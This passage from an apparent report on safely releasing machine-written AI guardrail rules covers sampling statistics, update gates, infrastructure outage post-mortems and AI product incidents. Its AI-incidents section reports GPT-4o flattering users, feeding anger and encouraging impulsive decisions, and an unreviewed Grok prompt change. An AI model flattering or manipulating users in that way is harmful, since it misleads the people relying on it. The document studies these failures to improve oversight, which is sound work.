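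*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the instructions or the reference documents change. A supplier that rents its model from another company may not know when the model changes. In a small manual study of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggests an unannounced change to the service as a possible cause. Chance could also explain this, given how much identical reruns can differ. In either case, a supplier that runs these tests only when it edits a rule would not notice the failure.

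### Why misses are harder to measure

Users know something went wrong when the guardrail blocks a harmless request, but they have no reason to complain when it allows a harmful one. The log records the harmful request as allowed, like about 994,000 others that day, with nothing to identify it as a mistake.

In the invented guardrail, about one allowed request in 10,000 is a miss. Suppose an update doubles the number of misses from 100 to 200 a day. Detecting the increase with 80% power would take a random sample of about 235,000 labelled allowed requests from each version. At one minute per label, labelling both samples would take one person about four years of full-time work.

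A test set of known harmful requests makes the same change easy to see. About 200 examples per version are enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. Such tests work very well for known threats, but attackers can invent requests unlike any in the set.

Language models can label live traffic cheaply, but when violations are rare, even a low error rate can make many of their flags false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms. Misses in the invented guardrail are a tenth as common as those violations, so the same model would produce about ten false alarms for every real miss. If the misses doubled, the total number of flags would rise by less than 10%.

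Sampling is more efficient when it focuses on requests where mistakes are likely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a method that samples suspicious cases more often, then gives each one less weight so that the overall estimate stays correct. If a second model could place 80 of the 100 daily misses among the most suspicious 1% of traffic, a reviewer would find about one miss in every 125 of those requests, compared with one in every 10,000 across all traffic. The reviewer would still have to sample the other 99%, because the second model may overlook the same attacks as the guardrail.

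Pal and colleagues report that Uber's reviewers check a sample of the cases where a stronger model agrees with the guardrail. If the sample contains no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common mistakes could be among those cases.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n. A reviewer who checks 300 agreements and finds no mistakes can rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, a 1% error rate would still mean 10,000 errors a day. Showing that misses are rarer than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 checks with no misses.

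The rule also applies to the clean records in earlier examples. SafeCoEvo's revised files produced no unsafe outcomes in 200 attack tasks, so the upper bound on their rate of unsafe outcomes is 1.5%. The monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* ran for 26 days after its repair without raising an alarm, but that record is compatible with a false alarm every nine or ten days on average. When n is very small, the exact formula works better than 3/n. For the four harmless cases in the monitor's offline test, it gives an upper bound of 53% on the false-alarm rate.

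Stanford can pre-approve a type of change after as few as three to five trouble-free runs. On that record alone, the failure rate could be as high as 63% after three runs or 45% after five. Pre-approval may be reasonable for restarting a server, because engineers also understand why the procedure is safe. The same record would be weak evidence for a rule-writing model, because the model produces something new each time.

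All these bounds assume that the cases are independent and resemble future traffic. If a model writes 4,000 variations of 30 examples, those cases are not independent. An attacker who finds one gap will use it repeatedly, however rare it was in the test.

### Small losses that add up

Every update in a series can pass its test while the guardrail gets worse. The gate that Ming and colleagues describe allows an update to lower the score on an earlier threat by up to 5 points. If a gate like this compares each version only with the one before, six updates could lower the score by 30 points, say from 95 to 65. Comparing each version with a fixed reference instead limits the total loss to 5 points, apart from measurement error.

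Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Their gate allowed an update to lose up to 5 points on either sensitivity (recall) or specificity (the share of healthy patients that the software correctly clears) if it improved on the other. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked acceptable on its own, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower.

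In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the final sensitivity in both:

| The gate compares each update with | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 0.788 | 0.697 |

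Comparing each update with the first version stopped the slow decline but let the software lose later improvements, since a version much worse than the current one could still be better than the first. Comparing each update with every approved version, under a stricter limit on testing errors, avoided both problems but slowed approval. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity was 0.753 under this policy, compared with 0.790 under a policy of approving everything.

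These guarantees hold only if the data have the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. In the 2019 simulations, when changing conditions altered which version was better, the strict policy did slightly worse on average than never updating. Attackers deliberately change the conditions a guardrail faces, so a supplier should keep the reference version fixed but test it on fresh requests.

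Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the software every couple of years, with updates approved automatically in between. At Sangfor's rate of 14 updates in two months, about 170 updates would pass between reviews, so it makes more sense to schedule guardrail reviews by the number of updates. The reviewer could run the current version and the last version a person approved on the same recent traffic and read a sample of the differences. This would also reveal policy drift that no score measures, such as an assistant no longer discussing debt.

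### When review is worth the delay

While an update waits, the old version keeps making the errors that the update would fix. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, measured this in simulations with 13 data streams, such as weather and airline records. Their system tested each retrained model in a canary before full release. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. On the weather data, the system spent 45.7% of its time in canaries and approved two models that were no more accurate than the old one. The simulations show that a canary can do more harm than good, but they counted all errors as equally bad and used no text, so they don't show that guardrails should skip canaries.

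Human review before release is worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's pay, if:

chance of a defect × chance that review catches it × damage > harm per day × days of delay

For the gambling update, assume that the supplier considers one miss as bad as ten false blocks. The new rule would stop 100 misses a day, so each day of delay does as much harm as 1,000 false blocks. Assume also a 10% chance that the rule wrongly blocks 200 requests a day from the small group, and that the supplier would otherwise take 60 days to find out, by which time the rule would have caused 12,000 false blocks. If a reviewer catches half of such defects, which is only a guess until experiments with real reviewers measure it, review prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 12,000 = 600 false blocks on average. Review is therefore worth a delay of up to 0.6 days, or about 14 hours.

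The supplier can also release the rule immediately, review it the next day and roll it back if necessary. The expected losses, in false blocks, are:

| Procedure | Loss from delay | Loss from defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no review | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Review first, one hour's delay | 42 | 600 | 642 |
| Review first, one day's delay | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Release, then review after one day | 0 | 610 | 610 |

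A quick review before release (expected loss 642) and a reliable review the next day (610) are about equally good here, since the inputs are too rough for that difference to be meaningful. Both are much better than a day's wait or no review. But if staff skip half of the next-day reviews because the rule seems to be working, the expected loss rises from 610 to 905.

The chance of a defect is the hardest input to estimate. A supplier whose first 14 updates all turned out well can rule out only a defect rate above 19%. If the rate were 19% instead of 10%, review would be worth a delay of more than a day.

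The same formula applies to a canary. For an update with a 10% chance of adding 1,000 false blocks a day for 60 days, a canary with 80% power prevents 4,800 false blocks on average. At 1% of traffic, the canary takes nearly nine days, and leaving almost all users without the new protection for that long does as much harm as about 8,500 false blocks. At 10% of traffic, it takes less than a day, and the harm from delay falls to the equivalent of about 800. A supplier could start at 1% for an hour to catch disasters, then widen the canary quickly.

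Releasing an update before reviewing it is a bad idea when a defect could do permanent damage on the first day. Suppose an update adds an exception that would prevent 1,000 false blocks a day, but there is a 1% chance that it lets attackers steal customer records, which the supplier considers as bad as a million false blocks. If review has a 50% chance of catching the defect, review before release prevents harm equivalent to 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 false blocks on average, which is enough to justify five days of delay. Reviewing the update the day after release would have no such benefit, because the records would already have been stolen.

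Automatic expiry, which removes a rule after a set time unless a person approves it, works best against temporary threats. If the gambling requests come from a campaign that ends after two weeks, a rule that expires then has an expected loss of only 280, even if nobody reviews it. Adding a review after one day reduces the loss to 150. Without expiry, the rule could keep blocking innocent people long after the campaign ends. Automatic expiry would suit Choi and colleagues' memory, which blocked many more harmless requests after learning from an attack.

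When a threat is lasting, letting a rule expire can do more harm than good. Removing an unreviewed gambling rule avoids an expected 20 false blocks a day but brings back 100 misses, which the supplier considers as bad as 1,000 false blocks. In that case, the deadline is useful only if it gets somebody to review the rule before it expires.

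## Incident reports from security software and internet infrastructure

Companies that defend computers and websites had to choose between speed and review long before language models could write rules. They usually release ordinary software in stages, first to their own staff and then to growing groups of customers. But attackers exploit a new weakness as soon as they learn of it, so some of these companies also built a faster channel that sends protective rules and settings to every customer almost at once. In each of the five cases below, a faulty change sent through such a channel caused an outage, and the company published a post-mortem, a report on what went wrong. People made most of these changes and conventional software generated at least one, but the post-mortems are still the closest precedent for releasing machine-written safety rules without sign-off.

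### A detection rule that crashed 8.5 million computers

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the program go through automated and manual tests, then go to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to other customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike classed detection rules as configuration data, which skipped those stages. According to TechTarget, before July 2024 CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers simultaneously. The staged release therefore covered Falcon's machine-learning models, which shipped with the program and whose weights nobody can read, but not the detection rules, which engineers could read.

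Each detection rule fills in a template, a form with fixed fields. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces what happened next:

1. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests did not reveal the mismatch, because every test rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never had to look the value up.
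3. CrowdStrike released four rules based on the template in March and April. None of them used field 21, and all of them worked.
4. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one required a particular value in field 21. An automatic validator compared the rule with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it.
5. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error brings down the whole computer.

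CrowdStrike's preliminary review gives three reasons for releasing the rules: the stress test in March, trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. Those four releases would have been weak evidence even about a similar rule, and they provided no evidence about field 21.

CrowdStrike's engineers write these rules, but neither report mentions a second person who approved this one. The Stack interprets the review as showing that the company relied on the validator for approval. A human approver would probably have passed the rule too, because the template's definition allowed it to use a value in field 21. To find the fault, the approver would have had to open Falcon's code and count the values it supplied. A program can do that more reliably, and CrowdStrike developed one on the day of the outage.

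Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines but included those of many essential services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that the outage led airlines to cancel 3,000 flights and delay another 11,800, and disrupted surgeries and emergency call centres. A canary release would have prevented almost all of this. The faulty rule crashed a computer the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of data exchange, so crashes would have appeared soon after release. If CrowdStrike had started with one in 1,000 of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed.

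CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, which protected the computers that had not yet received it. Those that had already crashed had to restart and stay online long enough to download the corrected file. Many crashed again first, because Falcon loads early in startup to catch attacks that begin there. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended restarting with a wired connection, because it connects faster than wifi. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, sometimes after finding the recovery key for its encrypted disk. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by July 29. A guardrail on the supplier's own servers would be easier to restore, but one that runs on customers' devices could have the same problem.

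CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages it calls rings. A rule starts with a canary group and moves to a larger group of customers only after a waiting period in which the company checks for crashes, slow performance and jumps in false detections. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, customers can set separate schedules for accepting rules on test systems, workstations and critical machines. CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports that Falcon can also switch a computer into safe mode after repeated crashes.

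CrowdStrike did not have to publish fewer rules after adopting these precautions. Two months after the outage, an executive told Congress that the company reviewed the updates more intensively but still released 10 to 12 a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). This is evidence that frequent protective updates don't have to reach everyone at once. Figures are missing for how long a rule now takes to reach the last ring and how many attacks succeed in the meantime.

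### A firewall rule that a reviewer had approved

Human approval did not prevent an earlier outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic to its customers' websites. Cloudflare's web application firewall is much like a guardrail, since it examines each request to a website and blocks the ones that look like attacks. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains how one new firewall rule took down the network for 27 minutes, at one point cutting Cloudflare's traffic by 80%.

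The engineers had followed the procedure. One proposed the rule, a reviewer approved it, and it passed a large set of automatic tests for both misses and false blocks. Cloudflare then released it in shadow mode, which records a rule's decisions without blocking anybody. But the rule still had to run, and running it used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic.

The cause was a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. Part of it meant "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Two "anythings" in a row can divide the same text between them in many ways, and the software tried one after another. Graham-Cumming shows that the simplified pattern takes 23 steps to match "x=x". It takes 555 steps if 20 x's follow the equals sign instead of one, and real web requests are much longer than that.

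The tests checked whether the firewall made the right decisions but not how much processing those decisions took. A few weeks earlier, engineers had also mistakenly removed a limit on processor use while trying to make the firewall more efficient.

An expert reader could have seen this fault. After the outage, Cloudflare's staff inspected all 3,868 of the firewall's managed rules by hand for similar faults. By then they knew what to look for, whereas the original reviewer may well have concentrated on which requests the rule would match, as most reviewers of a safety rule would. A checklist that included running time might have helped more than a second approval.

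Cloudflare released its ordinary software in stages over hours or days, first to a location that only employees used, then to one with some non-paying customers, then to three canary locations. Firewall rules skipped these stages by design and could usually reach every Cloudflare machine in the world in under 2.3 seconds. The first alarm came three minutes after the release, so even a short stop at the employees' location would probably have been enough to catch the fault.

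The rollback plan required building the complete firewall twice, which took too long. Staff also struggled to reach their own tools, which ran behind the network that had failed, so they switched off the entire firewall worldwide. Traffic recovered within two minutes, but the firewall stayed off for another 43. During that time, customers lost the protection of thousands of sound rules, although Cloudflare's other defences kept working. A guardrail supplier that can only switch off everything would face the same choice, and would be much better off with a way to withdraw a single rule.

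The faulty rule made a minor, non-urgent change to how Cloudflare detected a familiar type of attack, but the procedure allowed any firewall rule to be released worldwide at once, as if it were an emergency. Afterwards, Cloudflare decided to release firewall rules in stages, as it did with other software, and to reserve immediate global release for active attacks.

### Blank fields at Google Cloud

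Staged release can also fail if the early stages never exercise what has changed. In June 2025, Google Cloud had an outage in the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check. The region-by-region release caused no failures because the new code would run only when a policy called for it, and no such policy existed yet. On June 12, a policy that did so entered the database with some fields mistakenly left blank, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so the checking system crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

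The staged release therefore did not test the part that failed. Google has since promised to roll out global data gradually as well, even where the business wants it everywhere almost immediately. A staged release of a guardrail could miss a fault in the same way. If a supplier tries a gambling rule on a canary group in which nobody mentions gambling, the trial will show no problems.

Google's full report does not identify who or what inserted the policy. According to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), Google's first analysis attributed the outage to an "invalid automated quota update", so probably nobody approved it. Anyone who opened the policy could have seen the blank fields, but only someone who knew they needed values would have objected. An automatic check for blanks would have been simpler than human review.

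Google was better prepared for a rollback than Cloudflare had been in 2019. Its engineers had built an off-switch into the new check. They found the cause within ten minutes and finished turning the check off within 40. Recovery in one large region still took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of the system restarted together that they overloaded the database.

### A file that software rewrote every five minutes

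Of these cases, Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025 most resembles a failure in a guardrail that updates itself. The company uses a machine-learning classifier to score how likely each request is to have come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on the score. The classifier depends on a "feature file", a list of the traits it considers. Software generated a new version of this file every five minutes, or 288 a day, and sent each one to the whole network. It would have been impractical for a person to approve every version.

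Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 that morning. After the change, the query that built the file also returned duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had room for 200. The bad version had more than 200. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but these numbers mean that the list more than tripled.)

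Cloudflare was running two generations of the software that handles traffic. The newer one crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older one kept going but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots then blocked large numbers of real people, and the software reported no error.

Rolling out the database change gradually made matters worse. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others were bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time and strengthened the suspicion. The gradual rollout did not contain the damage, because each file built from the database still went to the whole network.

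The main outage lasted from about 11:20 to 14:30, although Cloudflare's later account puts it at two hours and ten minutes. Once the engineers had found the cause, restoring an old file was quick. But they first had to stop the software that generated new files, because it could have replaced the good file with another bad one within five minutes. A supplier whose model writes safety rules also needs to be able to stop the model. If it only withdraws a rule, the model will still be given the failures that led to the rule and may write it again.

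A person who read the bad file would have noticed the duplicate entries, and a program could have rejected the file because of them. A reviewer of the permission change would have found the fault much harder to spot, because it was in a query elsewhere that relied on the old permissions. Cloudflare's first remedy was to check the files its own systems produce as strictly as it checks files from customers.

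### An urgent fix and an old bug

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare had another outage (Cloudflare, 2025). That week, researchers had disclosed a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and the React team gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0 (TechInformed, 2025). Cloudflare's firewall needed to inspect larger requests to protect customers against the flaw, so engineers raised the amount of each request it could hold from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

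Cloudflare's engineers released this change gradually, then noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool and nobody needed it at that moment, so the engineers turned it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. This second change triggered a bug that had been in the older traffic software for years. Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic showed errors for about 25 minutes.

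The failure occurred in a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. Staff followed the standard procedure for it, which was much like a standard change and had worked in earlier incidents. But again the past successes did not cover the new case, because staff had never used the kill switch on this type of rule, in which one set of rules starts another. Switching a rule off is also a change to the system, even though suppliers usually think of it as the safe option, so they should test it on each kind of rule before they need it.

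Cloudflare's report doesn't mention whether a second person approved the switch-off. Anyone who did would have seen a request to disable an unused test tool, and could have found the bug only by tracing old code that the request didn't change. The work that led to the outage was meant to protect users, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025).

### The "Fail Small" programme

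Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan called "Fail Small", which took priority over all other work. The company acknowledged that it had staged its software releases but not its configuration changes. It concluded that near-instant global release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". This conclusion is striking from a company that had advertised its speed for years, though it came right after two embarrassing failures.

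Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on May 1, 2026, that the work was complete. According to Cloudflare, a new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the effects and reverses it automatically if something goes wrong. It can handle both a data file like November's and a switch like December's.

Cloudflare's servers now also keep using the last good file, where possible, if they receive a new one they cannot read. If there is no good file, each product either fails open, letting traffic through unchecked, or fails closed, stopping it. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection because letting in an unchecked visitor is usually better than taking the website offline. The choice is harder for an AI guardrail, because failing open would let through every harmful request and failing closed would block every user. Keeping the previous version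 avoids both problems in most cases and loses only the newest protection.

People still review code under the new arrangements. Cloudflare's engineers have turned the lessons of past incidents into written standards, and AI reviewers check all code against them. When an AI reviewer finds a possible violation, the change needs additional manual review. The AI therefore directs human attention to riskier changes rather than approving safer ones itself.

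Some of Cloudflare's systems now send changes to free customers first. This makes commercial sense, but it would be an unreliable early test for a guardrail. People who use a free chatbot ask different questions from a bank's customers, so a rule could pass the first stage without being applied to the requests it gets wrong.

Cloudflare believes the new system would have prevented both outages. This is plausible, since both faults showed up almost immediately. But the staged release Cloudflare decided on in 2019 covered only its firewall rules, and six years later its feature files and configuration switches still went to its whole network at once. In its 2026 announcement, Cloudflare also promises gradual release only "in most cases", so some changes can presumably still skip it.

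### What approval and staged release would have changed

| Incident | Did a person approve the change? | Could a reader have seen the fault? | Would a canary have limited the damage? | Did rollback limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | An automatic validator passed it; the reports mention no human approver | Only by comparing the template with Falcon's code | Yes, computers crashed almost at once | Only for computers that had not received the rule |
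| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Yes | Yes, with expert knowledge | Yes, probably within minutes | No, it was too slow, so staff switched off the whole firewall |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Probably not; Google first described the update as automated | Yes, some fields were blank | Yes, if it had covered the policy data as well as the code | Yes, though one region took much longer |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Nobody approved the individual file | Yes in the file, but hardly in the permission change | Yes | Yes, after about three hours, mostly spent on finding the cause |
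| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Staff followed a standard procedure; the report mentions no separate approval | Hardly, because the bug was in old code | Yes | Yes, after about 25 minutes |

A canary release would have limited the damage in all five cases, as long as it applied to the thing that had changed. A careful human reader had a realistic chance of catching the fault in three, and in one of those a reviewer had looked at the rule and approved it. In the other two, the changed item looked correct and the fault was elsewhere in the system. The same will often be true of a safety rule that depends on other components, such as the small program that decides which files are temporary.

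This does not mean that suppliers can do without approval. Most of these faults were technical, and a simple automated check could have found several of them. Any engineer would have agreed that a rule that crashed every computer it reached was faulty, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss gambling, and a canary release cannot settle that disagreement.

### The price of slow protection

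In May 2019, two months before the firewall outage, Cloudflare used the same fast channel to protect customers from a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Attempts to exploit the flaw rose sharply soon after it became public. If Cloudflare had first run the rule in canary locations for days, it would have reached other customers after many of the attacks.

Failures were also rare compared with the number of changes. Cloudflare's firewall team handled 476 change requests in the 60 days around the 2019 outage, or one every three hours, and the company had not had a global outage for six years. CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 updates a day come to around 4,000 a year. Cloudflare generated a new version of its feature file every five minutes, or about 100,000 a year. Almost none of these updates led to a public report.

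Holding every detection rule for a day of human review would keep CrowdStrike's customers a day behind, and the reviewer would probably still have missed the fault in field 21. An hour in a small canary release would have caught it with far less delay. For faults that show up quickly, the record therefore supports a short staged release for everything and a faster route for attacks in progress. Even the faster route can begin with a few minutes on the supplier's own machines.

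However, an update that caused no outage may still have been a bad one. Some of the 476 firewall changes could have blocked legitimate visitors for months, and the post-mortem was not about that problem.

The reports are also a biased sample, because companies write them only after failures. A bad rule that a test catches before release does not get a post-mortem, so every change described here had passed whatever tests it faced. Leaving out the successful catches makes both tests and reviewers look less effective than they are. A reviewer approved the faulty firewall rule in 2019, but there is no count of the bad rules that reviewers had rejected. Graham-Cumming mentions that the employees-only stage frequently catches problems in ordinary software, but those catches don't appear in the public record.

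The companies also choose what to explain. They describe technical failures in detail, down to the line of code, but say much less about who made a decision. For three of the five incidents, the reports don't show whether a second person saw the change before release. A regulator would learn little from these reports about whether sign-off works.

### Loud failures and quiet ones

These outages were easy to detect. In each of the three Cloudflare incidents, an automatic alarm went off about three minutes after the trouble began. A canary works well in such cases because counting crashes and error pages can be automated and doesn't require knowing what the right decision would have been.

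A bad safety rule may cause neither crashes nor slow responses, since a wrong refusal is still a normal, polite answer. AI companies have had changes in their own products that caused problems without these signs. A canary release monitored only for crashes and response times would not catch a rule that stops people from blocking gambling payments on their own cards.

The infrastructure reports also describe some quiet failures, but in much less detail. Cloudflare dated its November error pages to the minute and named the services they affected. For customers on the older software, where every visitor looked like a bot, it reported "large numbers of false positives" without giving a figure. During the same outage, its email filter lost access to one of its sources and became worse at recognising spam, while messages kept arriving as usual. Cloudflare's 2019 report does not estimate how many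 attacks got through while the firewall was off.

CrowdStrike's new release process can catch some quiet failures, because it checks for a sudden rise in false detections as well as for crashes. But a small group of wrongly blocked users would not produce such a rise. Cloudflare's new safeguard against bad files would not help these users either. Its servers fall back on the previous version of a file when they cannot read the new one, but they would still read and load a rule that blocks the wrong people.

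## Incident reports from AI companies

AI companies have released changes that caused no crashes and triggered no alerts but made their products behave worse. People made these changes, and most of them affected a model or its instructions rather than a guardrail, so the incidents are weak evidence about how well machines write safety rules. They are better evidence about whether the people who approve a change notice a problem, who notices it if they don't, and how quickly the company can undo the change.

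### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company approved a sycophantic model update. The update combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

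The offline tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who had the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good test results and released the update.

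The small A/B test made this mistake more likely, although a canary release, which works in much the same way, would have limited the damage in all five infrastructure outages. The test measured whether users liked the new version, and people often like flattery, so a larger test would only have strengthened the case for release. A guardrail supplier that judged its updates by user satisfaction would have a similar problem, since few users object when a guardrail allows their harmful request.

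The testers' impressions were more accurate than the measurements, which is some of the best evidence for having people examine a change before release. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that blocked every update somebody found slightly off might release very few. The testers also seem to have had no power to block the update, and OpenAI overruled their advice.

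By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI recognized that the update was a mistake. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A guardrail supplier could similarly correct a faulty classifier with a quick written rule while it restores the old version.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

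OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems with deception, reliability or personality would be grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. Following these promises would have changed the decision in April, but they don't specify who gives the approval or who makes the decision if testers' impressions conflict with measurements.

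OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Users had complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. The word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch, but this did not seem alarming, so the habit continued until it became much more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

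OpenAI then found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as other users. The training for this personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. These metaphors then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers in training.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same behavior. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its programming tool.

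A guardrail's policy could drift in the same way. If a supplier trains each version of a classifier partly on text that earlier versions produced or approved, a slight tendency to refuse questions about debt could grow from one version to the next without anyone choosing it. Returning to the previous version would not help much if that version already had the tendency.

The goblin report is the kind of open communication that OpenAI had promised. But staff and users again noticed the problem before testing revealed it, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone approving these models' behaviour before launch, though someone may have done so.

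### Changes to Grok's instructions

Unlike OpenAI's update, a change at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bypassed an approval process. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody altered the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. Grok's replies then included claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change by the following evening.

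In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said it already had a review process for prompt changes and that someone had circumvented it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Evidently someone at xAI could deploy a new prompt without review, so the process depended on people choosing to follow it. Uber's guardrail process is stricter in this respect, because the program that drafts a change cannot activate it.

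xAI announced two main remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. It kept the first promise at least initially. Newsday found the instructions on GitHub that Thursday, including one that told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

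In July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the new instruction and users' objections to it, which suggests that outsiders could still read the prompts. Grok published extremist posts that same week, and xAI blamed a faulty update.

Publishing the prompts let the public object to the instructions, but only once they were in use. The prompts also don't show whether anybody reviewed a change first, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether xAI kept its second promise. Even a perfect review process would not have stopped the instruction about the media if xAI's managers wanted it, though approval would at least have established who was responsible.

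### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that it had approved, tested and disclosed, but users rejected the safeguard within hours.

The safeguard applied to requests for help with building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic secretly reduced the quality of the answers. Fable's other new safeguards openly passed a request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a classifier detected a forbidden subject. The original description of the secret safeguard, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists its methods: rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer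 than 0.1% of organisations.

The effect on a few customers could have been much larger than this average. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably use Claude more than most customers, so the true share may have been lower, but it would still have been well above 0.03%.

Outsiders found the passage in Anthropic's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics included people who usually support AI safety measures. Many thought a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. Anthropic apologised and announced on June 10 that it would make the safeguard visible. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) records the replacement on June 11.

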